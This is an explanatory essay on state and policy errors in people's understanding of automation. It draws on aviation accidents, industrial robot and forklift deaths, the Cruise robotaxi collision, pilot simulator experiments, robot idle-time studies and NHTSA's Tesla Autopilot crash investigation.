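The officers were wrong about the receiver's mode, and a policy error about the alarm helped keep them from finding out. They had seen the GPS fail before, in episodes they called "chopping", when the map on the radar display jumped about and the autopilot's loud alarm usually sounded. They could easily have concluded that bad GPS data would always set off the alarm. That isn't true when the receiver switches to dead reckoning and stays there, and the NTSB thought the officers probably didn't know this.

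The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automation first among the causes, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on the clues. It also judged that an alarm that kept sounding until someone silenced it would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. This is plausible, since they could hardly have ignored such an alarm for 34 hours, but it is a judgement about one voyage, not a test result.

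### Strasbourg: the wrong mode, probably

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain while descending towards Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The pilots had planned to approach a different runway but changed their plan late. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the captain briefed the new approach with a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. That angle corresponds to a descent of about 800 feet per minute, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit the mountain about 45 seconds later.

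The A320's autopilot had two modes for controlling a descent. In one, the pilot chose an angle, and in the other, a vertical speed. Both used the same knob and display window, and a push-button switched between them. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". A pilot who dialled in the angle from the briefing without realising the autopilot was in vertical speed mode would have got a descent about four times too steep.

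The French commission that investigated the crash could not establish that the pilots had mistaken the autopilot's mode. According to the FAA's summary, the commission considered it "quite probable" that the pilots either misunderstood the mode or set the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the control panel malfunctioned. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993) describes an unintentional command, caused by incorrect knowledge of the autopilot's mode, as one of several theories. The Aviation Safety Network goes further than the commission by presenting the mode mix-up as fact.

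The match between 3.3 degrees and 3,300 feet per minute is strong evidence that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, but weaker evidence of how it got there. A failed push-button would have produced the same figures. The pilots would still have been wrong about the mode, but because of a fault rather than because they had forgotten to press the button or pressed it badly.

The autopilot's mode was also visible, both beside the number and on the pilots' main displays. In this respect the A320 was better designed than the *Royal Majesty*'s console. But the two pilots had never flown together, spoke little and left out required callouts, and both were occupied with lining the aircraft up with the runway. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it. He may have noticed that something was wrong, but he did not correct it in time. Air Inter had not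 fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system, which might have prompted the crew to pull up.

The captain had 8,806 hours of flying experience but only 162 on the A320, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). Six weeks before the accident, he had reported another A320 descent that steepened unexpectedly, to 5,000 feet per minute. He overrode the autopilot, and the airline and manufacturer never found the cause. The commission does not connect the two events, and the earlier descent took place in a different mode, but the captain had been surprised by the aircraft before and had recovered when he noticed in time.

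After the crash, the display window was changed to show vertical speed in full, as "-3300". This makes the two modes easier to tell apart without requiring pilots to learn anything new. It would help little if the only problem were that pilots didn't understand what each mode did.

### Asiana 214: a faulty idea of the rules

The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 is a useful contrast. The pilots let the Boeing 777 get too slow on the approach, and it struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three passengers died. The pilot flying had expected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, to maintain the speed. But after he selected a particular autopilot mode and pulled the thrust levers back, the autothrottle went into a "hold" mode, which left the levers where they were.

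The NTSB found that the pilot misunderstood how the autothrottle and autopilot worked together, which is a policy error. It partly blamed the system's complexity and inadequate training and documentation. The pilot had also missed the change of mode, but a clearer display might not have helped him if he didn't know what the autothrottle did in "hold". At Strasbourg, by contrast, if the mode theory is right, the captain could have learned all he needed to know from one glance at the correct part of the display.

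### Machines that stopped and started again

Accidents with industrial machines often leave less evidence, because there is no voice recorder and the only witness may be dead, but in some the sequence of events is still clear. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes the death of a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water bottling company in Washington State in 2015. The warehouse used driverless, laser-guided forklifts. When a forklift's sensors detected an obstacle, it sounded an alarm and stopped, then restarted by itself as soon as the obstacle was gone. To prevent the restart, a worker had to put the forklift in emergency stop before clearing the obstacle.

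The man heard the alarm and went to the forklift. Investigators believe he tried to pull away a piece of plastic that had stuck to the forks, without using the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the sensors' view. When the plastic came off, the forklift resumed its task, and the forks came down and crushed him.

We can't tell from this sequence of events what the man was thinking. He may not have known that the forklift would restart by itself, which would be a policy error. He may have known this but thought it was already in emergency stop, which would be a state error. Or he may have understood both the rule and the state, and expected to get clear in time. Schoonover and colleagues report that the investigators recommended training, reminders and spot checks. The emergency stop protects workers in all three cases if they use it every time.

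A similar accident happened to the worker mentioned earlier who cleaned a sensor and was struck when the robot resumed its program. OSHA blames insufficient safeguards and the failure to cut the power, and does not discuss what he expected. In another OSHA example, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm hit the maintenance worker's hand. He may have been right that the robot was off when he started, but his knowledge went out of date when someone else changed the robot's state, as with the two-mode arm described earlier.

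Not every unexpected movement fits this pattern. Schoonover and colleagues also describe an operator who was moving the power cable of a remote-controlled demolition machine when he bumped the controller at his waist against it. The machine moved, crushed him against a wall and severely injured him. He had just been driving it, so he probably knew it was live, but he gave it a command by accident.

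OSHA also gives a likely example of policy error. While a worker was programming a robot, it struck him with a movement he did not expect. OSHA lists several possible causes, including that he did not know the program. If he didn't, he could have known exactly which step the robot had reached and still been surprised by the next one.

### The 1984 die-casting death

On 21 July 1984, a robot at a die-casting plant pinned a 34-year-old man against a steel post. He died five days later, in the first publicly documented death caused by a robot in the United States. *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, by NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, recommends that training courses stress the sentence "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped". But it does not establish that this robot had stopped, or that the man thought it had.

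The robot took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and put them into a press, in a 27-step cycle that lasted about a minute. A safety rail surrounded the area, with gaps of 32 and 19 inches at its ends. The man either climbed the rail, went through it or walked through a gap. His reason is uncertain, but he had an air gun with him, and several colleagues thought he had gone in to clean scrap metal off the floor. A worker at the next station heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look.

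The man had 15 years' experience in die casting and had completed the manufacturer's robot course three weeks earlier. The course had warned him not to enter while the robot was operating. His colleagues had seen him inside while it was running and had given him the same warning. This makes it less likely that he went in only because he thought the robot was idle. He may have relied on his knowledge of the cycle to stay out of its way.

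A detail in *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) supports a different explanation. The robot's rear end swung round when its arm moved, and could trap a person against the steel post that the plant had installed to limit erratic movements of the arm. Sanderson and colleagues write that neither the man nor the management had recognised this danger. He could therefore have known that the robot was running, and even which step came next, without realising where its back would go. That mistake would be closer to a policy error than a state error.

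Sanderson and colleagues compare his death with four earlier ones in Japan. A repairman climbed a safety fence while a robot was operating, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. Another worker climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part, and the robot crushed him. A third stepped between a robot and a planing machine, and restarted the robot before he was completely clear. The fourth died when a colleague started a welding robot, either without checking where he was or without realising that he was still within its reach.

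The table separates what the machines did from what the evidence shows about the people's beliefs:

| Accident | The machine beforehand | What the person believed about it |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless forklift, 2015 | Stopped by an obstacle, then resumed | Unknown |
| Robot with a dirty sensor | Stopped, then resumed when the sensor was clean | Unknown |
| Assembly robot under repair | Apparently off, until a colleague tripped the switch | Probably that it was off |
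| Japanese welding robot | Not running, until a colleague started it | Probably that it would stay still |
| Japanese robot beside a planing machine | Not running, until the victim restarted it | Probably that he had time to get clear |
| Japanese robot beside a grinding machine | Running | Unknown |
| US die-casting robot, 1984 | Probably running | Unknown, but he had entered before while it ran |

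Sanderson and colleagues found that all five people who died had experience and training, had gone in to fix something, and were struck from behind. These deaths do not show whether experience raises or lowers the risk of each entry, because people who work with robots every day also have the most opportunities to be hit by one. Their being hit from behind suggests that they were not watching the robot. People may turn their backs on a robot because they think it is inactive, or because they know it is moving and think they are out of its reach.

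### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. She had been crossing against the signal when a car with a human driver hit her in the next lane and threw her into the path of the taxi, which had nobody aboard. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) assembles a timeline from an investigation that Cruise commissioned, mainly from the technical report by the engineering firm Exponent.

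| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The taxi's left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | Its front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
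| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip by slowing the car |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

Cruise later described the taxi's rule for what to do after a collision in a recall notice filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The taxi would pull out of traffic in many cases and stay where it was in others, depending on what it had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape on the side, but it is disastrous when a person is under the car, and Cruise acknowledged that the taxi should stay still in that case.

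The software chose the wrong response because it had the wrong information. Passages from the Exponent report quoted by The Autopian explain that just before the impact, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them, but it did not identify them as part of a person or keep track of them. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software also failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it overestimated the need to move.

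Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Koopman objects that this rules out only defects in the narrow sense, because the system as designed could not handle the situation. He argues that the taxi should have accounted for a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away and then disappeared from its tracking. Both descriptions fit a robot that follows its policy but has a wrong estimate of the situation. The policy was also partly at fault, because it allowed the car to move again without anyone checking that this was safe.

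Bystanders could see that the taxi had run over someone, but not that its software had registered a side impact. Even if they had known the rule in the recall notice, they would probably have expected the taxi to stay where it was. The better they understood the rule and the situation on the street, the more confident they would have been in this wrong prediction. Anyone who ran to help would have been approaching a car that was about to move.

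A signal would have done little for them in this case, because the taxi was stationary for only about a twentieth of a second, too short for anyone to read a light and react. Koopman suggests that the car should have had to get a remote operator's permission before moving again. That would have given people time to discover its mistake, whether or not the car displayed what it had registered.

Cruise had remote staff, but they connected to the car when it was already pulling over. A law firm's investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, quotes notes in which one operator recalled seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. People watching through the car's cameras could apparently understand what its software had missed, but not in time to stop the car.

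The company's own staff then got the taxi's behaviour wrong. Less than three hours after the collision, they drafted a statement for reporters that the car had come "to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The communications team did not yet know about the second movement, and the short video then available did not show it. They had little reason to suspect it, since most people would expect a car that has just run somebody over to stay where it stopped. An engineer told colleagues about the movement at 3:45 the next morning, after looking at technical data.

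Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

### How often it happens

One well-documented accident is enough to show that a mechanism is possible. The *Royal Majesty*'s log and later tests of its equipment established that the GPS receiver could change mode without any visible change at the console. That would still be true if an officer had noticed the letters in the chart room and corrected the course. Similarly, the forklift's restart rule was the same whatever the man who died under it believed.

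It is much harder to find out how often people misread machines in this way. Early counts of robot accidents mostly record what the worker or the robot was doing. Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish series of 36 injuries, of which 14 happened while the robot was operating normally and 15 during repair, programming or set-up. In 1977, Sweden had about one robot accident for every 40 robots. These figures come from the early years of industrial robots, so they are a poor guide to the risk today, and they don't show how many of the injured workers thought the robot was off.

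Later records have not solved this problem. OSHA cites an estimate of more than 2 million industrial robots in workplaces worldwide at the end of 2018, which gives a rough figure for how many robots people might misjudge. But according to Schoonover and colleagues, robot-related injuries have no standard code, and workplace injury databases lack details of how such accidents happened. The investigators in Washington State look for cases by searching injury records for keywords, so a total compiled this way would depend partly on whether the person who filled in the form used the word "robot".

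Even a complete count of accidents would leave out most mistakes, because people who misread a machine usually come to no harm. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had seen the GPS receiver in dead-reckoning mode before, and nobody investigated how quickly they noticed. We cannot work out how dangerous each mistake is without knowing how many times people noticed in time or were lucky. The Tesla investigations discussed later at least cover many crashes involving similar systems, so those crashes can be compared.

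Evidence of what people believed about a machine's state also depends heavily on who survived and what was recorded. The ship's officers could explain why they trusted the console, but they had reasons to present themselves favourably, and one of them had already lied to the master. At Strasbourg, the cockpit recorder picked up the captain's briefing, so investigators knew he intended a 3.3-degree descent but not which mode he thought he was in. The die-casting plant had no recording. Researchers who study pilots in simulators can ask them which mode they think the autopilot is in and compare the answer with the actual mode, without waiting for an accident.

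## Experiments on people who must judge a machine's state unaided

In a flight simulator, experimenters can make the automation do something awkward and see whether the pilot notices. They can also ask the pilot what the automation will do next, which helps separate policy errors from state errors. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, did this with 20 airline pilots and the flight management system of a Boeing 737-300, a computer that stores the planned route and can fly the aircraft along it. Pilots enter targets such as an altitude or a speed, then press a button to engage the mode that brings the aircraft to them. The system also changes mode by itself, such as when the aircraft reaches its target altitude.

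Fourteen of the 20 pilots had flown this aircraft for an airline and had on average about 1,000 hours in cockpits with this kind of automation. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. Each of the 20 flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a trainer that had the real instruments but did not move. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller, and an observer noted what the pilot did and said.

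### Rules the pilots did not know

Fewer than six of the pilots had any difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse in rare and urgent situations. Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked them how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the autothrottle keeps pushing the engines towards takeoff power, so a pilot who pulls the levers back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or the levers will advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots omitted this step. Three of them realised their mistake when the experimenters asked about the autothrottle directly. Of the four who got it right, one thought disconnecting the autothrottle was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise.

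The approach mode, which follows radio beams down to the runway, caused similar trouble. Eight pilots engaged it without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level. Once the mode had locked on to the beams, pilots could leave it in three ways. Three pilots knew all of them, seven knew none, and another seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that wouldn't. With another aircraft in the way, those last seven might have tried a method that didn't work first.

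Sarter and Woods count the takeoff question as a test of mode awareness, in which they include understanding what a mode does and anticipating the next change. But the question gave the pilots their speed, which determines what the autothrottle is doing. They lacked the rule linking the two, so most of their errors were policy errors, and a display that showed only the current mode would not have corrected them.

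According to Sarter and Woods, 15 per cent of the pilots knew how the autothrottle's modes changed during takeoff but failed to use this knowledge when they had to abandon a takeoff. They call this *inert knowledge*. A written test can therefore overstate how well someone knows a policy, because the π̂ that matters is the one they use at the time, which may differ from the one they can recite.

Some pilots were also unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. One commented after the flight, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can get by for years with a few familiar modes, so they seldom discover what they have misunderstood about the others.

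### Modes the pilots lost track of

The experiment's best test of state awareness came during the final descent, when the experimenters cut off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides the aircraft down at the right angle. The aircraft kept descending at its current rate, and the glideslope indicator and guidance bars disappeared from the main display. Nobody timed the pilots' reactions precisely, but some took several minutes to realise what had happened, even though they were looking at that display. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing something from a display is a poor way to signal a problem. The unlit detection lamp in the earlier pedestrian example has the same weakness.

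Pilots also sometimes entered a new target but forgot to engage a mode that would use it. Five of the six trainees did this, nine times in all, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots did, once each. Those who forgot presumably thought the automation was pursuing the new target, which would be a state error, but the experimenters did not record what they believed. Experience seems to have helped here, whereas expert users of the text editor vi made no fewer mode errors than newcomers. Experience may have helped pilots more because engaging a mode is a fixed last step in their procedure and can become a habit, while an interrupted typist has to remember which mode he left the editor in.

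Each kind of error can also make the other more likely. Pilots who miss a mode change cannot connect it with what the aircraft does next, so they don't learn the rule, and without the rule they have no reason to look for the change. Only five of the 20 pilots could name both of the main messages that the mode display shows during the takeoff run, so most of them would have found it hard to notice if one was missing. In their later review, Woods and Sarter found that automation surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, its users have gaps in their understanding, and it gives them little feedback.

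### Looking at a mode without taking it in

In a study published in full in 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator to find out whether they looked at the mode display. When the mode changes, a green box appears around the new mode for ten seconds. The pilots failed to look at it within 20 seconds after 34 per cent of the changes they had made themselves, 31 per cent of the automatic changes they had reason to expect, and 40 per cent of the less expected automatic changes. These figures come from *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020).

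The first of these figures matters because, although a pilot who has just pressed a button knows which one it was, the press may not have worked or may have engaged something else, and the pilot would learn this from the mode display. The third figure is more worrying, because the display may be the only warning of an unexpected change before the aircraft does something different.

Pilots rarely remarked on a wrong mode even when they looked at it. Three times during each flight, the experimenters made the system show a mode that was wrong for that phase and left it there for several minutes. Eleven pilots looked at the first false mode, and ten looked at each of the other two. A pilot remarked on the mistake in only one of those 31 cases.

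In another test, the experimenters put the autopilot into a mode that holds the cruising altitude and will not start the descent. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure the autopilot was in the right mode before the descent was due. Nine others looked at the indication of the wrong mode but didn't change the mode. The remaining seven either didn't look at it or looked while the eye tracker had lost their gaze. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that many of the pilots who failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why the aircraft had stayed level.

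A pilot who looks at a display showing the wrong mode and does nothing may not have registered the mode, which is a state error. Alternatively, the pilot may have read it correctly without knowing that the aircraft won't descend in that mode, which is a policy error. The eye tracker gives the same record in both cases, so Sarter's team also asked the pilots how each of these modes behaves. They found gaps in the pilots' understanding as well as failures to look.

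Airlines often train pilots to call out each mode change so that both pilots know about it. Björklund's team tested how well this works in an experiment (also summarised by Mumaw and colleagues). Six crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice, and the mode changed 521 times. The pilots made only 146 callouts, and in 114 of them the pilot spoke before looking at the display, announcing the mode they expected. That mode would usually be correct, but if the automation had done something else, the callout would have passed one pilot's mistake to the other.

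Eye movements are imperfect evidence of what a pilot knows. A pilot who never looked directly at the mode might still know it, because pilots can notice some changes in their peripheral vision, and a pilot whose eyes rest on the display may be thinking about something else. Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other measures, such as briefly hiding the display and asking for its current value, asking how a mode behaves, and recording what the pilot does. The answer about the current value reveals the pilot's estimate of the state, ŝ, and the answer about behaviour reveals π̂. The pilot's actions show the preparation that follows from both.

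Sorted this way, the pilot experiments contain clear cases of each error and some that could be either:

| Test | What the pilot had to go on | Result | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | The experimenters gave the speed | 16 of 20 forgot or did not know to disconnect the autothrottle | Mostly policy |
| Leave the approach mode | The experimenters gave the mode | 7 of 20 knew no way to do it | Policy |
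| Notice that the glideslope has failed | Symbols missing from the display | Some took several minutes | State |
| Notice a false mode | The mode on the display | One remark in 31 cases where a pilot looked | State or policy |
| Prepare to descend | The mode on the display | 16 of 20 did not correct the mode | State or policy |

### How long to wait before walking up to a robot

An industrial arm may have no display that a person outside its fence can read, so the person knows only how long it has been still. In *Human Perception of Robot Safe Speed and Idle Time* (1990), Rahimi and Karwowski tested this situation with real robots. An arm stopped as part of its program, and people were to enter its work area once they judged that it had stopped because of a malfunction.

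Recording when a person enters the work area measures preparation directly, because the person acts on a belief about the arm's state before the arm gives any further sign of it. Someone who waits *w* seconds before entering will be inside when the arm restarts if *w* is less than the programmed pause of *p* seconds. Experimenters can therefore use a group's waiting times to calculate what share of the group would be inside at the restart for any length of pause. Asking people whether they think the arm is safe would not reveal this, because they might say yes and still hang back.

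Waiting longer does make a fault more likely, but perhaps less than people think. Suppose that one stop in a hundred is a fault, that a faulty arm stays still until someone attends to it, and that 5 per cent of programmed pauses last more than ten seconds. These figures are invented. After ten seconds of stillness, the probability of a fault is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17.

The arm has been still for longer than 95 per cent of its normal pauses, but it is about five times as likely to be waiting as to have broken down. Someone who reasons only that "it never stops for this long" overlooks that faults are much rarer than pauses.

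The task also assumes that a malfunctioning robot is safe to approach, which isn't necessarily true. On the Hyundai arm described earlier, a minor fault leaves the drive power on. A person who enters because of a supposed fault may therefore be making a policy error as well as a state error. Unless participants know how long the program's pauses can last, their waiting time reflects ignorance of the program as well as difficulty reading the arm. To isolate the state error, an experimenter would have to teach them the whole program first.

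*Perception of safe robot idle time in virtual reality* (Or, Duffy and Cheung, 2009) repeated the idea with 32 people and a simulated robot. The robot's size and speed significantly affected how long an idle period people considered safe. It makes sense to be more careful around an arm that can do more harm. But an arm's size doesn't indicate why it has stopped, and its speed is at best a weak clue, if faster robots happen to run programs with shorter pauses. People who judge by size and speed are adjusting to how bad a mistake would be, but this doesn't make them any better at telling whether they are making one.

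Ng, Duffy and Yucel (2012), in *Impact of dynamic virtual and real robots on perceived safe waiting time*, compared virtual robots with real ones, varied the robot's size, speed and type, and exposed people to a virtual accident. People considered similar waiting times safe in both settings, though Ng and colleagues found large differences in other respects. Virtual reality seems a reasonable substitute for a real robot, at least for studying waiting times, and it lets people enter a robot arm's path without risk of injury.

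In earlier Japanese experiments by Nagamachi, which Helander and Karwan describe, participants made a judgement instead of an entry. In one, the pause test mentioned earlier, students thought a pause of three or four seconds was long enough to pick up a part from under a robot's arm, whether the arm moved at 14 or 46 centimetres per second. Nagamachi thought that even those pauses would be unsafe in real life, and that the robot should have been switched off.

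His students also stood as close to an approaching arm as they thought safe. Their median distance was 1.3 centimetres from the slowest arm, which would cover that gap in 0.09 seconds, and 19.5 centimetres from the fastest, which would take 0.42 seconds. Both times are shorter than the 0.53 seconds that people in the button experiment described earlier took on average to stop an arm. The students could see that the arm was moving and how fast, so they had misjudged their own reactions rather than the robot's state. Someone who has misread the state has just as little time to react and is also taken by surprise.

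### Teaching people the policy

Participants in the idle-time experiments had to guess at the robot's program, whereas Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, showed people the state and tried to teach them the policy. Their policies were neural networks, which have no list of rules that a person could read, and nobody can watch such a policy act in every possible situation. Huang and colleagues proposed showing people only the policy's *critical states*, the few in which the robot's choice of action matters a great deal. For example, a car on an empty motorway can speed up or slow down a little without consequence, but it has to brake when the car in front brakes hard.

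They define a critical state in two ways. One uses the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices:

H(π(·|*s*)) = −Σ π(*a*|*s*) log π(*a*|*s*),

where the sum runs over all actions *a*. Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action in state *s* and highest if it picks every action equally often. A state is critical if its entropy is below a threshold *t*. This only works if the policy behaves randomly when its choice doesn't matter, and a policy trained purely to collect reward might always do the same thing in every state. Huang and colleagues therefore trained theirs to maximise reward plus a bonus for entropy.

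The other definition uses Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward that the robot has learned to expect if it takes action *a* in state *s*. A state is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

max Q(*s*, *a*) − mean Q(*s*, *a*) > *t*.

In the video game Pong, a paddle can move up, move down or stay still. If the ball is about to pass above it, the values might be 0.9 for up and 0.1 for each of the others. The average is 0.37, so the difference between the highest value and the average is 0.53. If the ball is flying away, all three actions might be worth 0.9, and the difference is zero. In practice, Huang and colleagues found this definition more reliable, because a policy can earn the entropy bonus in ways unrelated to how much its choice matters.

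Both definitions are meant to pick out the states that the robot treats as critical, which may differ from the states that really are critical. If a driving policy's critical states include an empty crossing or leave out a red light, a person can see that the policy has learned something wrong and decide not to use it.

Their first experiment tested this on Pong with 72 people recruited online, divided among six conditions. In five, participants saw a set of critical states that the researchers had assembled by hand. One set was correct, and the others contained a mistake, such as a missing critical state or a wrong action. In the sixth, participants learned only that the policy won 95 per cent of the time. All participants then looked at six game positions, two of which were truly critical, and said for each whether they would take control from the policy.

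People who had seen the policy take a wrong action trusted it less and were more likely to take over. But nearly half of those who had seen the correct set, in which the policy handled similar positions correctly, would also take over in a critical position. If the groups were equal in size, that is five or six people out of twelve, so the proportion is very uncertain. Taking over also had no downside for them, since they only answered yes or no, whereas waiting for the car in the pedestrian example did. Someone with the slightest doubt about the policy could therefore avoid the risk by taking over. Still, a few good examples clearly did not convince everyone that the policy would act correctly again.

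The participants could see the ball and both paddles, and the experiment gave them no reason to think the policy acted on anything else. The state term in the equation from the theory section was zero, so the experiment tested only policy knowledge. It cannot show whether people who have learned a policy can also tell which state the robot is in.

The second experiment, with 60 people, had the same feature. Participants saw a motorway from above and compared two learned driving policies that crashed about equally often, though one failed in a few simple traffic situations. Huang and colleagues showed some people ten critical states for each policy, and others either a minute of driving or randomly chosen states. Only those who had seen the critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy. This is good evidence that people learn a policy better from well-chosen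 examples than from watching it drive.

But such teaching could do harm when the robot's belief is wrong. Huang and colleagues argue that a person should leave the robot alone in a critical state that it has already shown it can handle. By this rule, a passenger who has seen the car stop for people on crossings should trust it when she sees someone on a crossing ahead. If the car's sensors have missed the pedestrian, she loses the time she had to brake. An experiment could test for this by giving the policy, in some trials, a different picture from the one the participant sees, much as Thellman and Ziemke did with their curtain.

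### Simulators, students and workers at risk

The pilots in these experiments were professionals using the instruments they flew with, so inexperience with aircraft doesn't easily explain their mistakes. But their error rate doesn't carry over to ordinary flights, because Sarter and Woods designed their flight around situations that had already given pilots trouble, and packed into one hour what a pilot might not meet in years. That 16 of 20 pilots mishandled an abandoned takeoff shows that the gap in their knowledge was common, not that pilots mishandle 80 per cent of real ones, where a second pilot might also catch the mistake. Being questioned about the automation throughout the flight probably made the pilots more alert to it than usual, so their everyday tracking of modes could be worse than these results suggest.

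With robots, the experiments are less representative of the people at risk. Helander and Karwan suspected that Nagamachi's laboratory setting had encouraged his students to call the longer pauses safe, and that the students might have judged differently in a real workplace. But operators could also be bolder than the students, who had never seen the arm before. An operator may have reached in during the same pause hundreds of times without harm, and may also have a production target to meet.

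In *A Comparison of the Psychological Effects of Robot Motion* (2023), a moving physical robot worsened people's task performance and raised their anxiety and workload. A virtual robot affected performance and anxiety similarly but had much less effect on workload, and people worked faster overall in virtual reality. Similar waiting times in the two settings are therefore reassuring about virtual experiments only when people have nothing else to do. A busy worker has less attention to spare for working out why an arm has stopped, and a virtual robot may not reproduce that pressure.

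Small experiments also cannot detect mistakes that are rare on any one approach to a robot but add up because people approach it so often. At the welding plant that Helander and Karwan visited, an operator went close to the robot's arm about 30 times a day to clean the tip of its welding torch, or some 7,500 times in a working year of 250 days. An operator who misread the arm's state once in a thousand approaches would make seven or eight mistakes a year. If 32 people each approached a robot once in a laboratory and none of them made a mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Helander and Karwan proposed watching robot operators unobtrusively at their real work. That would capture the habits and pressure of the job, but an observer would still need a way to ask what the operator thought the robot was doing.

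## Drivers of partly automated cars: defect investigations, road studies and surveys

Millions of people use partly automated cars on ordinary roads, and many of these cars record which functions were on before a crash. This provides some of the evidence from everyday use that is missing for factory robots.

A partly automated car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, but the driver must watch the road and take over whenever the system misses something. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The system combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, with lane centring, which steers. The cruise control can also run without lane centring.

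A driver can think the car is steering when only the cruise control is on, which is mode confusion. A driver can also know that the car is steering but wrongly think it has registered a stopped lorry ahead, which is a state error about the robot's belief. Crash records easily mix both with policy errors, in which drivers overestimate what the system does about an obstacle it has detected, and with cases where drivers are looking at their phones.

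### The Autopilot crashes

In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. Autopilot combines Tesla's cruise control with its steering function, Autosteer. By the time the agency closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. According to its closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. It sorted the other 467 into three groups. A companion document, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), gives the number of fatal crashes in each.

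| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes | What the driver may have got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 | Was not watching, thought the car had detected the obstacle, or overestimated the system |
| The driver's own steering switched Autosteer off, apparently by accident, and the car left the road or its lane | 111 | 0 | Thought the car was still steering |
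| The car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 | Thought the system could cope with the road |

The last column is an interpretation, since NHTSA had no record of what the drivers believed.

The 111 crashes in the middle row are the best evidence of mode confusion. Autosteer resisted when a driver turned the wheel. If the driver turned it hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed, so on a straight road it would have briefly behaved much as before. Degani's cruise control had a similar flaw. NHTSA examined 55 of these Autosteer crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

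Even so, NHTSA wrote only that the drivers in these 111 cases "may have inadvertently or unknowingly deactivated Autosteer", so the figure is not a count of confused drivers. Some may not have been paying attention to the steering. Others may have known that they had interrupted Autosteer but expected it to resume once they stopped steering, as lane centring did in the other makers' systems that the agency tested. A driver with that expectation is wrong first about the policy and then, when Autosteer stays off, about the mode as well.

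The frontal crashes are harder to interpret. For 109 of them, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. The time was at least five seconds in 59 cases and at least ten in 19 of those. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Most of these drivers evidently weren't ready to act, but a driver who is watching the hazard and waiting for the car to brake leaves much the same record as one who is looking at a phone.

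Drivers are more likely to look away from the road if they think the car can handle the driving. A crash attributed to inattention may therefore have begun with a mistaken belief about what the car had detected or could do, though drivers without any automation also look at their phones.

### The recall

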